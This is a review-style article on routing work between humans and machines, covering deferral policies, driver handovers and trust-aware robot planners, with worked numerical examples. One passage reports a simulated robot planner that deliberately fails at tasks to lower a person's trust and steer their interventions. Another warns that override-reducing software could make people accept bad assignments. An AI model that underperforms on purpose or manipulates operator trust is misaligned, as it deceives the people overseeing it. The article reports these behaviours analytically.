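Ana would get all three purchases if there were no limits. With limits, a router that takes the purchases in order gives the first to Ana, the second to Ben and the third to the machine, for an expected 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.70 = 2.59 right answers. The best plan gives the first to the machine, the second to Ben and the third to Ana, for an expected 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.90 = 2.70. Ana gets the purchase she is most likely to get wrong because the others fall furthest short of her on it.

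With hundreds of cases and several analysts, nobody can check every plan by hand. Alves and colleagues use optimisation software that returns the best plan it has found within a time limit. A single model supplies the probabilities for the whole team. It takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn from records in which only one analyst answered each case. The workload limits apply only at the last step, so a company can change them every morning without retraining anything.

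The test used bank account applications, about 1.1% of which were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these among a classifier and nine analysts. The analysts were simulated, though their errors depended on many features of an application instead of on a single type. The system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Because the test gave each analyst and the classifier roughly a tenth of the cases, it shows how well the system matches cases to people but provides little evidence about how many cases a company should leave to the machine.

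### When cases have to wait

Planning a batch works only if the cases can wait until the batch is complete. When they arrive one at a time, each deferral puts another case in the expert's queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out the best policy for a language model backed by human experts who are always right. The system should defer an answer when its expected error cost is higher than the cost of the review plus all the waiting that the deferral causes, including the delay to later cases.

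Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 10 and each minute until the expert finishes a case costs 2. The expert needs two minutes per case on average, and no more cases will arrive. If the queue is empty, deferring a case costs an average of 10 + 2 × 2 = 14, so the system should defer if the model's chance of being right is below 86%.

| Cases already waiting | Cost of deferring one more | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
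|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 86% |
| 5 | 34 | 66% |
| 10 | 54 | 46% |

An answer with a 60% chance of being right goes to the expert when five cases are waiting but not when ten are. In a busy office the cut-offs would be lower still, because each deferral would also delay cases that haven't arrived yet.

The paper compares this policy with one that ignores the queue, on medical exam questions answered by a small Qwen language model. When the expert cleared every case before the next arrived, taking the queue into account made no difference. When the expert was slower and cases piled up, the policy that ignored the queue did much worse.

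Lykouris and Weng earlier studied a related problem in content moderation, where the system also decides which waiting post a moderator should see next. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, their system trains its classifier while it runs, using only posts that moderators have finished reviewing, but the ideal policy they compare it with assumes that moderators review every admitted post immediately. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* makes its own ideal policy wait in the same queue as the system under test, so the comparison shows more fairly how much the system loses by having to learn.

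### Learning only from deferred cases

A system that learns while it runs can get stuck on an early mistake. Suppose a language model is right on 60% of a certain kind of question. There's a 22% chance that the first three answers the expert checks are all correct. A system that relied only on those three answers would put the model's accuracy at 100% and stop deferring such questions to the expert. Since it gets the true answer only when it defers, it would then have no data showing that the model is wrong on 40% of them.

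The remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes making a choice that looks worse in order to learn from it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* does this by using a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the record. If all *n* checked answers of some kind were correct, the estimate is

exp(−(ln *T* + ln ln *T*) / *n*)

where *T* is the number of rounds the system will run. For 50,000 rounds, three correct answers give an estimate of 1%, 30 give 64% and 100 give 88%. The system therefore keeps deferring until it has good evidence, and its caution has a price. With the cut-off of 86% from the queue example, the expert would have to check 88 answers of a kind that the model never gets wrong.

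The paper proves a limit on the total extra loss compared with a policy given the model's true accuracy from the start. In the worst case, this loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so running the system 100 times as long leads to about ten times the total extra loss, or a tenth as much per round. If the true accuracies are all well away from the cut-offs, the extra loss grows only with the logarithm of that number.

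That method assumes the experts' accuracy is known and learns the machine's. When an expert's accuracy is uncertain too, the system can lose track of it in the same way. Mou and colleagues note that if the system has stopped sending an expert cases because she was tired, it can't detect that she has recovered. They suggest deferring to her occasionally just to gather feedback.

The X-ray example shows what this might cost. The router there keeps the 60 routine films in every 100. Sending the radiologist a random 5% of these means 3 extra readings and, since she is 8 points less accurate on them, 0.24 more errors. Suppose the hospital reads 100 films a day. It would then take about six weeks to collect the 130 routine readings needed to distinguish 98% from 90% reliably, and if her accuracy changed during that time, the router would be slow to respond. Checking more films would be faster but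 would cost more. The hospital could also let the network's answer stand and only record hers, which avoids the extra errors but not the extra work. (She might also take less care over readings that don't count.)

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers teams whose members come and go. The router considers only the experts who are present, and the scores of absent experts don't affect its training. After each case, it learns only whether the answer or expert it chose was right, so on a small share of cases it picks at random from all the possible answers and available experts.

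Exploring at random with one radiologist means choosing between "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" and asking her. One of the two diagnoses is always right and she is right on 88% of films, so a random choice is right on about 63%. Exploring this way on 5% of films would lose about 1.5 correct answers per 100 films, six times as many as the extra readings would.

Dang and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the total extra loss grows no faster than the number of cases to the power of two thirds. With ten times as many cases, the total is at most about 4.6 times as large, so the average extra loss per case roughly halves. No hospital could justify giving patients random diagnoses in the meantime, but it wouldn't need to if it eventually learned what each patient had. It could then check whether the network was right and whether the other diagnosis would have been. Random choices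 would be useful only for deciding when to ask the radiologist, because the hospital can't know the radiologist's answer without asking.

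## Can competence routing steer a robot or a vehicle?

A hospital can eventually find out what each patient had and count how often the human and the machine were right. In driving, nobody can look up the correct steering angle for a given moment. Driving is also continuous, so engineers have to divide it into steps, and the human may look better over the next tenth of a second while the machine looks better over the next ten seconds.

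Each action a robot or vehicle takes changes the situation that follows. If software lets a car drift towards the edge of the road, the situation is harder to handle when a person takes over than it was when the drift began. The handover also takes time and attention. Most of the evidence for competence routing comes from separate classifications, where these difficulties are small or absent. If a network misreads one X-ray, for example, the next one is no harder to read.

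### Comparing futures

For separate cases, a router can compare the two sides' expected errors on the case at hand, and *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) shows that the best policy for a given level of triage is a cut-off based on those errors. A router for a vehicle has to compare what would happen from now on. If the machine is driving, the router should hand over to the human when

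*F*(human) + *s* < *F*(machine)

Here *F*(human) is the expected cost of the rest of the trip if the human takes the next step, *F*(machine) is the same if the machine takes it, and *s* is the cost of switching. These costs replace the true answer, so somebody has to decide how bad a near miss is compared with a late arrival. The router can choose again at every later step, so *F*(human) is calculated on the assumption that the router chooses well from then on, rather than that the human drives all the way.

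Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, use a rule of this kind, with an added penalty for each step that a given driver is in control. They solve it backwards from the last step, where the router compares only immediate penalties because no steps follow. This gives the penalty for arriving in each possible situation at the last step, which the router uses to choose a driver at the step before, and so on back to the start.

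Switching drivers carries a penalty, so the right driver depends on who is already driving. Suppose *F*(human) is 10, *F*(machine) is 11 and a switch in either direction adds 2. If the machine is driving, it should continue, since 10 + 2 is more than 11. If the human is driving, she should continue too, since her *F* is already lower. The router changes the driver only when the other driver's *F* is lower by more than 2, which stops it from passing control back and forth over small differences.

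### A takeover that comes too late

Suppose a self-driving car reaches a stretch of faded lane markings that takes six seconds to cross, and the human at the wheel has been looking at her phone. (The figures here are invented.) The machine's expected loss on this stretch is 3 points a second and an attentive human's is 1 point, so a router that compared those two figures for the next second alone would hand over control. But for her first two seconds of driving, this human's expected loss is 9 points a second, because she doesn't yet know what is around the car.

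Over the whole stretch the machine loses 6 × 3 = 18 points, while the human would lose 2 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 22. In the rule, *F*(human) is 6 points and *s* is 16, because she would lose 8 extra points in each of her first two seconds. The machine should keep driving even though she is the better driver on this road. A handover would lose fewer points only if the stretch took more than eight seconds.

It would be better to hand over before the markings fade. On clear road, say, the machine costs half a point a second, an attentive human 1 point and a human who has just taken over 2 points. The table covers the last two seconds of clear road and the six seconds after it:

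| | Clear road, 2 seconds | Faded, first 2 seconds | Faded, last 4 seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 1 | 6 | 12 | 19 |
| Handover where the markings fade | 1 | 18 | 4 | 23 |
| Handover two seconds earlier | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The early handover is by far the best, although it first replaces the better driver with the worse one. The example also shows that the effect of a switch depends on where it happens. The same two seconds of confusion add 16 points on the faded stretch and only 2 on the clear road.

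### Learning to switch on a simulated road

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested their method on a simulated three-lane road divided into a grid of squares. At each step the car moves one row forward and the driver chooses left, straight or right. Clear road carries no penalty, grass a penalty of 2, stone 4 and a square with another car 10. They trained the machine driver on roads that started without traffic. A formula stood in for the human driver, estimating the penalties of the three squares ahead with some random error. This simulated human drove worse than the machine on empty roads and generally better in heavy traffic.

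The router started without any of this information. Over 20,000 short drives, it learned to leave quiet roads to the machine and switch to the human as traffic built up. When the researchers set the penalties for switching and for the human's time to zero, it switched to the human more often in heavy traffic. They also proved that the total extra penalty, compared with the best possible switching policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average extra penalty per step shrinks.

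The router separately learns what each driver tends to do in a given situation and what happens on the road after a given action. The paper's later title calls this a two-layer decision process. Because the road is the same for all drivers, several human-machine pairs can pool what they learn about it. With one pair, the method did about as well as a general-purpose learning algorithm, but with ten pairs, each with a different simulated human, its total extra cost was much lower.

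While learning, the router assumes the best outcome its data still allow, so it tries handovers it knows little about. This is harmless on a grid but could kill someone on a motorway. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts from recordings of the human driving alone. The first stage uses these to train the machine driver and the router without any driving. In the second stage, human and machine drive together and training continues, because people may drive differently when control keeps changing hands.

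Their tests used a similar grid and again a simulated human. In one test, the human failed to notice other cars and the machine failed to detect grass. The trained team did better than either alone, with the machine in control for about 45% of each drive. In another test, a penalty for every step of machine control represented a human who wanted to keep driving. The machine's share of control fell to about 25%, and the router reserved it for dangerous situations.

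In a third test, takeovers were risky because the human overlooked other cars at the moment of taking control. No recording of the human driving alone could show this weakness. Straitouri and colleagues compared their full method, in which the machine kept learning alongside the human, with a router whose machine driver stayed fixed after the first stage. In one drive, the router with the fixed machine handed control to the human because the machine couldn't see a stone ahead, and the human steered around the stone into the path of a car. The full method's router left the machine in control at that point. The full method did better in this test, although the two versions had performed about equally in the earlier ones.

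This second stage took 200,000 simulated drives of 20 steps each. At one step per second, the same training with a real person would take about 1,100 hours of driving, and for much of that time the router would not yet have learned which takeovers to avoid.

Each of these methods covers about half of the takeover problem. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues penalize each switch but assume the human drives as well immediately after taking over as at any other time. Their penalty depends only on who hands over to whom, so it would be the same for the 16-point switch and the 2-point one. Straitouri and colleagues let a takeover affect the human's driving but include no separate penalty for switching. A router could account for the delay in the faded-markings example by tracking how long the human has been in control, provided somebody had measured how people drive in those first seconds.

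### Handing over before things go wrong

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) focuses on the advantage of an early handover. It deals with long treatment, where a drug chosen today affects which drugs will work in five years. At each step, the router compares deferring to the expert now with waiting at least one more step, taking into account all the deferrals that may follow.

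The router learns only from existing records, because experimenting on patients to train it would be unjustifiable. The records leave some doubt about how patients respond, so the router samples many models of the disease that are consistent with them. If deferring to the expert now gives the better long-term result in 70 of 100 such models, even after a penalty for the expert's time, the router estimates a 70% probability that deferring helps. It defers if this probability exceeds a threshold set in advance.

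An artificial test shows how ignoring later rewards can make a router defer too late. A patient passes through eight states over 15 steps. State 6 has a reward of −5 and every other state a reward of +1. The machine makes its mistakes in states 2, 3 and 4, where they raise the chance of reaching state 6 later. A router that uses only the immediate reward doesn't defer in those states, because the reward there is still +1. It defers once the patient is in state 6, whereas the full method defers in states 2 to 4.

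Joshi and colleagues also used a diabetes simulator and the records of 32,960 people with HIV. The scores below are total rewards, so higher is better, but they can't be compared between rows:

| Test | Machine alone | Expert alone | Router using immediate reward | Full method | Steps deferred by full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 51% |
| Diabetes | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 40% |
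| HIV, first comparison | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, second comparison | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

Looking ahead made almost no difference for diabetes, where the effects of a dose soon appear. For HIV, where the virus evolves in response to drugs over years, the router using immediate rewards did worse than the expert alone. The full method's lead over the expert is about as large as the margin of error in the first HIV comparison, but clear in the second.

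These results provide little evidence about takeovers, because the router applies the same penalty to every deferral and the expert can step in for a single decision with no loss of skill. These assumptions are reasonable when decisions come every 15 minutes, as in the diabetes test, or every few months, as in the HIV records, but not for a driver.

None of the three studies tested a router with a real person taking over from a machine. The drivers and the diabetes clinician were simulated. The HIV "experts" were treatments taken from guidelines or suggested by clinicians who worked with the researchers. No patient received a treatment because a router chose it, so the HIV scores are estimates.

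### Switching when progress drops

Robotics researchers have tested a simpler method related to competence routing with real operators. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) built a controller for a wheeled robot that either drives itself to a point on a map or follows a person's joypad. Control is *mixed-initiative*, meaning that either the person or the software can switch between these modes at any time. The software switches modes based on how well the robot is doing, not on the operator's trust.

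A route planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if nothing unexpected were in the way. The error *e* is the difference between that speed and the robot's actual speed towards the goal. Since a robot often slows down for a moment without being in trouble, the software smooths the error at each update:

new average = 0.06 × *e* + 0.94 × old average

In the first version, the software switched modes whenever this average passed 0.07 metres per second. If the robot stopped completely, *e* would be 0.1 and the average would take about 20 updates to pass that limit. Chiou and colleagues chose both settings to match when operators in an earlier experiment had switched modes themselves. But this version switched far too often in a pilot test, so they replaced the sharp limit with a more gradual one. They also added a rule against switching while the robot reverses,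 because a reversing driver is probably trying to get out of a corner.

The controller measures only the current driver's performance. When that driver does badly, the controller switches to the other one on the assumption that it can do better. Like the abstaining classifier, the controller can therefore hand over to a driver that does even worse. A full comparison would require predicting how the idle driver would do, which is hard to learn because only one drives at a time.

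In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. At some points the researchers added noise to the robot's sensors, which impaired its own navigation. At other points they gave the operator puzzles with rotated shapes. The two disturbances never overlapped, so whenever the robot or the operator was impaired, the other was not, and the experiment's design ensured that the controller's main assumption held.

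| Who could switch modes | Average time | Switches per run | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 seconds | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Software only | 392.3 seconds | 3.1 | 28.9 |
| Both | 374.2 seconds | 13.6 | 33.2 |

The gains look substantial, but practice may explain some of them, because the first row comes from a session with the same 16 people seven months earlier. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) later examined how much training operators need on the same kind of system. When both the operator and the software could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four of the 16 people it made none. Knowing that the software would step in may still have helped. One operator remarked that even a neglected robot would at least do something meaningful.

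The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve operators had to find hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood for disaster victims, and mark them on a floor plan. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway. The operators averaged 366 seconds with the joypad alone, 328 when they could switch modes themselves and 350 when the software could switch too. Only the difference between the first two figures was statistically significant, so the experiment found no benefit from letting the software switch. With so few people, it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

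Chiou and colleagues blame what they call a "conflict for control". Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software still had the centre of the room as its goal, so it treated the detour as poor driving and took over, and the operators then took control back. Runs with the software had 15.1 switches on average, compared with 9.1 without it. Runs took longer when the software switched more often. This could mean the conflict slowed people down, or that the software stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

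A better estimate of driving skill would not have prevented this conflict, because the operators and the software were pursuing different goals. The sequential rule has the same weakness, because it compares expected losses under one fixed set of penalties. If the human changes her destination, the router will still measure her driving against the old one and rate good driving as bad. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting the operator's intentions and letting her refuse a switch in the middle of a manoeuvre.

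A further experiment suggests that operators can learn to work with such a controller. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had ten people share mode switching with the controller on a simulated robot for five runs each, while ten others did all the switching themselves. Among those who shared the switching, average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. People who felt that they and the robot understood each other's intentions finished faster and switched modes less often. There was no significant link between trust and speed, but the experiment had little chance of detecting one because it had only ten people in this group and nearly all of them rated their trust close to the top of the scale.

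## When is operator trust the better signal?

In Chiou and colleagues' experiments, operators took control back when the software switched modes at a bad moment. When a person can take over at any time, an allocation lasts only if that person accepts it. Unlike an estimate of competence, an estimate of trust can help predict whether they will. Trust is also easier to observe. A rescue robot can count how often its operator overrules it from the first minute, but it may take days to find out which of them made the better decisions, and it may never be known.

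### A robot that starts with the bottles

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues study a robot arm that clears a table while a person watches. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object. The team scores these points:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
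| Water bottle (three of them) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The robot's planner keeps a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7. Chen and colleagues built the planner's model of people from the choices and trust ratings of 222 online participants. One part of the model predicts how trust changes after a success, a failure or an intervention. The other part turns trust into *b*, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with the object, and predicts the chance that the person lets it continue:

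1 / (1 + e^(−*v*)), where *v* = *b* × (points for success) + (1 − *b*) × (points for failure)

A person who gives the robot a 50% chance of success lets it take the glass only 5% of the time. This rises to 86% for a person who gives it a 90% chance. For a bottle, the figures are 62% and 71%, because dropping one carries no penalty.

The trust-based planner started with the bottles, where people rarely interfere, and left the glass until last, when people had seen the robot succeed. The comparison policy ignored trust and started with the glass because it was worth the most. In an online experiment with 201 people, the trust-based planner scored significantly more points, and people stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. With a real robot and 20 people, they stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can. Average trust did not differ significantly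 between the two groups, so the planner probably gained mainly by attempting the glass at a better time.

The robot never failed in these experiments, so a system that assigned objects by competence would have given it every one. Wary people would still have stopped the robot when it got to the glass. Knowing how people would react was therefore more useful than knowing how competent the robot was.

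The paper also reports that maximising trust does not maximise performance, but this result comes from simulations. Chen and colleagues assumed that the robot would break the glass 90% of the time, so an attempt was worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average. They also cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and let the robot fail on purpose. The planner then tried the can first to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person didn't step in, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to make the person more likely to take over at the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the robot handling the glass by about 12 percentage points.

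Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, with no real people involved, this planner averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The planner also needed the probability that the robot would break the glass, so it relied on an estimate of competence as well as trust. The robot had to drop bottles only because it couldn't speak and ask the person to take the glass.

### Reading trust from commands

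Li and Zhang adjust a robot's authority more directly. In their simulated earthquake rescue, a person works with two robots to find and evacuate victims. One building has a gas leak that only the robots can detect, and the gas will eventually explode. The person can ask a robot what it is doing or send it to a building. A robot that disagrees with an order can obey or refuse, and its autonomy level sets how often it refuses.

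The software infers trust from the timing of the messages. During practice, one robot has an autonomy level of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the participant rates their trust in each. The software uses the practice data to learn how that person's trust affects the rate of each kind of message, while allowing for habits such as repeatedly contacting the same robot. During the mission, it updates its estimate of trust after each stretch of messages.

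Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator asks for a robot's status on average once every five minutes when they trust it and three times when they don't. If the software starts at even odds, the probability of distrust rises to 79% after five minutes with three questions and falls to 12% after five minutes with none. But operators may also ask more questions because the situation has become more dangerous, and the software could misclassify their worry as distrust.

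While the team is working smoothly, the robots' autonomy rises and falls with the operator's estimated trust. At the start of a mission or after a loss of trust, the robots also try to build trust by explaining their decisions, asking for confirmation before going against an order, or giving their estimate of how likely a danger is.

In an experiment with 16 students, this strategy raised the share of missions without an explosion to nearly 100%, significantly above the baseline, and the students sent fewer commands. The time taken for successful missions did not differ significantly. All 16 students preferred the strategy, although two still wanted a way to override the robots manually.

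The baseline also matched authority to trust, so these results don't show that such matching works. Its robots kept a fixed autonomy level based on the trust each student had reported after practice. The better strategy added continuous updating and explanations, and the experiment can't separate their effects. I suspect the explanations accounted for much of the improvement, since the person learned from them about a danger that only the robots could detect.

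### Changing what the person sees

A system can also use an estimate of the operator's trust to set how much information it shows, while the operator still makes every decision. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, tested this with a simulated robot that scouts buildings for gunmen. Half the buildings contain gunmen, and the robot's reports are right 70% of the time. Searching in light armour takes 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen are inside. Searching in heavy armour always takes 7 seconds.

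When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following its advice averages 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. A person who always trusted the robot would average 8 seconds per building, one more than if they always wore heavy armour. To do better than 7 seconds, people need more information. The fullest display provides seven thermal images from inside the building, but these take time to examine.

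The software estimates trust from whether people follow the robot's recommendations, and mental workload from how quickly they respond. When it estimates that someone trusts the robot too much, it shows more information. Akash and colleagues fitted the software's model to data from 196 people, then tested the adaptive display on another 197. Decision quality and speed were both between those of the fullest and simplest fixed displays. Adapting the display therefore let a designer choose a compromise between accuracy and speed, but it didn't beat the best fixed display on either.

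Trust in this model is almost the same as agreement. A person in the high-trust state agrees with the robot 97.9% of the time, and one in the low-trust state disagrees 99.7% of the time. The trust estimate after a decision therefore reflects little more than whether the person has just agreed with the robot.

### What each method needs

| | Competence router | Trust gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to past cases | Usually needed for training | Not needed to run the gate, but needed to check whether it improves decisions |
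| Records of human decisions | What people answered, and whether they were right | How people treated the machine, such as overrides, questions and ratings |
| Data on a new operator | Often many answers for each kind of case | A questionnaire or a short practice, or none if one model serves everyone |
| Speed of updating | Limited by how soon the correct answers arrive | Possible after every interaction |
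| Detail | Can differ for each case if the features allow it | Often one level for the whole machine, though a gate can measure trust by task |
| New kinds of case | Estimates may be badly wrong | Old trust may carry over, unless the operator notices that something has changed |
| If the estimate is wrong | Cases go to the weaker party | The machine gets more or less authority than the operator would accept |

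A gate can also fail even when it measures trust perfectly, because it will give the machine too much authority if the operator's trust is misplaced. A router with perfect estimates has no equivalent problem.

The gate's clearest advantage is that it can start immediately. When a team deploys an untested robot, the operator's reactions may be the best evidence available, provided they depend at least partly on how well the robot is performing.

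### When trust is evidence of competence

Trust follows competence most closely when operators see how each attempt turns out. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 students supervise a simulated robot that collected groceries while they also kept a cursor on a moving ball. After each attempt, the students rated their trust on an 11-point scale. On hard objects, which had an obstacle in front of them, trust changed roughly as follows:

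new trust = 0.92 × old trust + 0.78 after a success, or − 0.43 after a failure

If the robot attempted only hard objects, without interruption, trust would settle at about 6 with a 75% success rate and about 2 with a 50% success rate. So trust reflects how well the robot performs, but after a change in the success rate, trust would take about eight attempts to move halfway to its new level. If the software can detect the same successes and failures, it can count them instead.

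The ratings also barely differed between easy and hard objects. The robot succeeded on 96% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, but average trust after a success was 7.38 for easy objects and 7.36 for hard ones. The students' actions were more informative, because they almost always let the robot continue with an easy object and were more likely to stop it on a hard one. An operator's decision to step in on a particular case can therefore be a better indicator of the machine's competence on that case than a general trust rating.

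An operator's decision to step in is most useful when she knows something the sensors miss, such as a wet floor or a damaged gripper. Suppose the robot would fail on 25% of hard objects, and the operator stops 60% of the attempts that would fail but only 10% of those that would succeed. When she stops an attempt, the probability that it would have failed is 67%. If she stopped 20% of both, that probability would stay at 25%, and her interruptions would give the software no information. An interruption usually prevents anyone from finding out what would have happened, so engineers would need to let some attempts continue where a failure does no harm.

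The word "trust" sometimes refers to an estimate of competence. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a system that assigns robot breakdowns to human operators and updates its estimates of their abilities based on whether they fix the problem. The system builds on an earlier framework in which such estimates are called "artificial trust". Because these estimates come from successes and failures, assigning tasks by artificial trust means assigning them by competence.

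### When trust changes for other reasons

A person's trust can change even when the machine's ability does not. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) measured trust with a dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share. Trust in the robot was significantly higher during mentally demanding tasks than during easy ones or at the start, but measurements after the tasks showed no significant difference. A gate that responded to this increase would give the robot more authority when the person had the least attention to spare for checking it. That might relieve an overloaded operator, but it would be dangerous if the robot also performed worse on those tasks.

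The amount of authority a robot has can affect how much people trust it. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people to guide a robot arm along a moving path. The arm's position was a weighted average of the person's input and the correct path, with the robot's share set at 0%, 20%, 60% or 80%. Trust ratings differed significantly between the low and high shares. A larger robot share also made the tracking more accurate by design, so the participants may have been reacting to better performance.

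Pan and colleagues had predicted that trust would rise with the robot's share. If it does, a gate could reinforce its own decisions. Suppose one operator starts just above the gate's threshold and another just below it. The gate would give the machine more authority with the first operator, whose trust would then rise further, and less with the second, whose trust would fall. After a few weeks, the same machine could have very different levels of authority with the two operators, even though their initial difference might have come from a single morning that went well.

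The penalty for a mistake affects agreement too. In the armour experiment, people were more willing to follow the robot when it recommended heavy armour than light, although both recommendations were right 70% of the time. This was sensible, because wrongly wearing heavy armour loses 4 seconds, while wrongly wearing light armour loses 16. But software that treats agreement as trust would register more trust in the robot when it recommended heavy armour, when people may only have been avoiding the larger penalty.

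Timing matters as well. In the table-clearing experiments, the same success raised trust more when it came early.

### Will the person leave the machine alone?

Trust is often a poor substitute for a record of results when judging who would do better. It is more useful for predicting whether the person will accept an allocation. A router gets 92.8 of the earlier 100 X-rays right, but if the radiologist replaces all of the network's answers with her own, the total drops to 88, the same as without a router.

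Mangalindan and Srivastava's grocery robot uses estimates of both its competence and the person's trust. The team gets 3 points if the robot collects an object by itself, loses 4 if it fails, gets 1 if it asks for help and gets nothing if the person interrupts. The robot has a 75% chance of collecting a hard object if it isn't interrupted, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Based on competence alone, the robot should always try, because asking is worth only 1. But the value of trying is really 1.25 times the chance that the person doesn't interrupt, so trying is better than asking only if that chance is above 80%.

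Mangalindan and Srivastava estimate the chance from the person's trust and from their engagement with the ball-tracking task. People who are absorbed in that task pay less attention to the robot and interrupt it less. Their fitted formula gives these values for hard objects, counting only the current attempt:

| Trust | Engagement (0–10) | Chance of no interruption | Value of trying | Better choice |
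|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 87% | 1.09 | Try |
| 3 | 8 | 75% | 0.94 | Ask for help |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 0.72 | Ask for help |

The robot's ability is the same in every row. On easy objects people almost never interrupt, so the robot should always try.

The full planner looks five attempts ahead, also counts points for tracking the ball, and includes the effect of the robot's choices on trust. In the fitted equation, asking for help with a hard object raises trust when trust is below about 6.5, so a request can also make later interruptions less likely.

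Mangalindan and Srivastava tested the planner against a baseline that accounted for how difficult the two tasks were and how often people interrupt on average, but not for the current person's trust or engagement. The baseline robot always tried by itself. Five people each completed 30 attempts with both versions. The median score was 65.75 with the planner and 57 with the baseline, and total interruptions were 16 with the planner and 23 with the baseline.

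None of the studies described here tests a trust gate against a competence router on the same task, and such a comparison may not exist. This experiment comes closest, but five people are too few to give a reliable estimate of the benefit. It also added trust and engagement together, so the improvement may have come from either. Both versions had access to the robot's success rates, so the experiment tests whether adding trust to a competence estimate helps, not whether trust can replace one.

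Acceptance also depends on the task. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) asked students how much they trusted OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, with several tasks. Their average trust was 3.10 for drafting e-mails and 3.95 for making a recommendation. Their desire to approve the agent's actions first differed much more, at 4.65 for e-mails and 2.50 for recommendations. The paper attributes this to discomfort with unapproved, irreversible actions, since a user can ignore a bad recommendation. Even if an agent writes better e-mails than its user, a system that sends them without asking may soon lose that user. A system that assigns cases by trust would need at least a separate trust estimate for each task.

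People may also accept an allocation more readily if they can change it. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two ways of sharing an assembly task between a person and a robot. In one version, people could influence the allocation with voice commands, and several who preferred it said they liked being in control or directing the robot. In the other version, only 31% recognized that the allocation depended on the task's constraints and on how far their hand was from the objects. People who don't know why the robot took a piece can't easily judge whether to object.

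When a router assigns a case wrongly, an override may be the only thing that prevents an error. Software that learns to reduce overrides could also make people accept bad assignments, unless it separately checks whether the router or the operator was right.

### Telling people who is more likely to be right

Another way to combine competence and trust is to estimate competence on each case and use that estimate to guide the person's trust. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Who Should I Trust*, on a task where people predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. The person always makes the final decision.

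The software first needs a human error model. A new user makes 20 predictions without help, and the software turns them into a set of if-then rules that the user can correct. For each new case, it finds the ten most similar past cases with known answers and checks whether the user's rules would have got them right. The estimated chance that the user will be right is the average over those ten cases of

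*w* × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if they are wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5, where *w* = 2 / (2 + distance)

A distant case therefore contributes a value close to 0.5, the chance of guessing a coin toss correctly. If all ten cases are at a distance of 0.5, *w* is 0.8. If the rules get eight of them right, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%. If the AI's confidence is 60%, the software encourages the user to rely on their own judgement.

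Ma and colleagues checked the estimates with 30 people. The rules predicted 80.7% of their later decisions. When either the person or the AI was right, but not both, the estimates picked the correct one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule of trusting the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%. In a separate small study, people's stated confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy, so asking them directly would not have worked.

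The main experiment had 289 valid participants in five groups. Each made 20 more predictions, on cases where the AI was right 70% of the time:

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The AI's answer and both estimates | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after their own if they were more likely to be right | 76.7% |
| An explanation every time, but the AI's answer only if the AI was more likely to be right | 75.4% |

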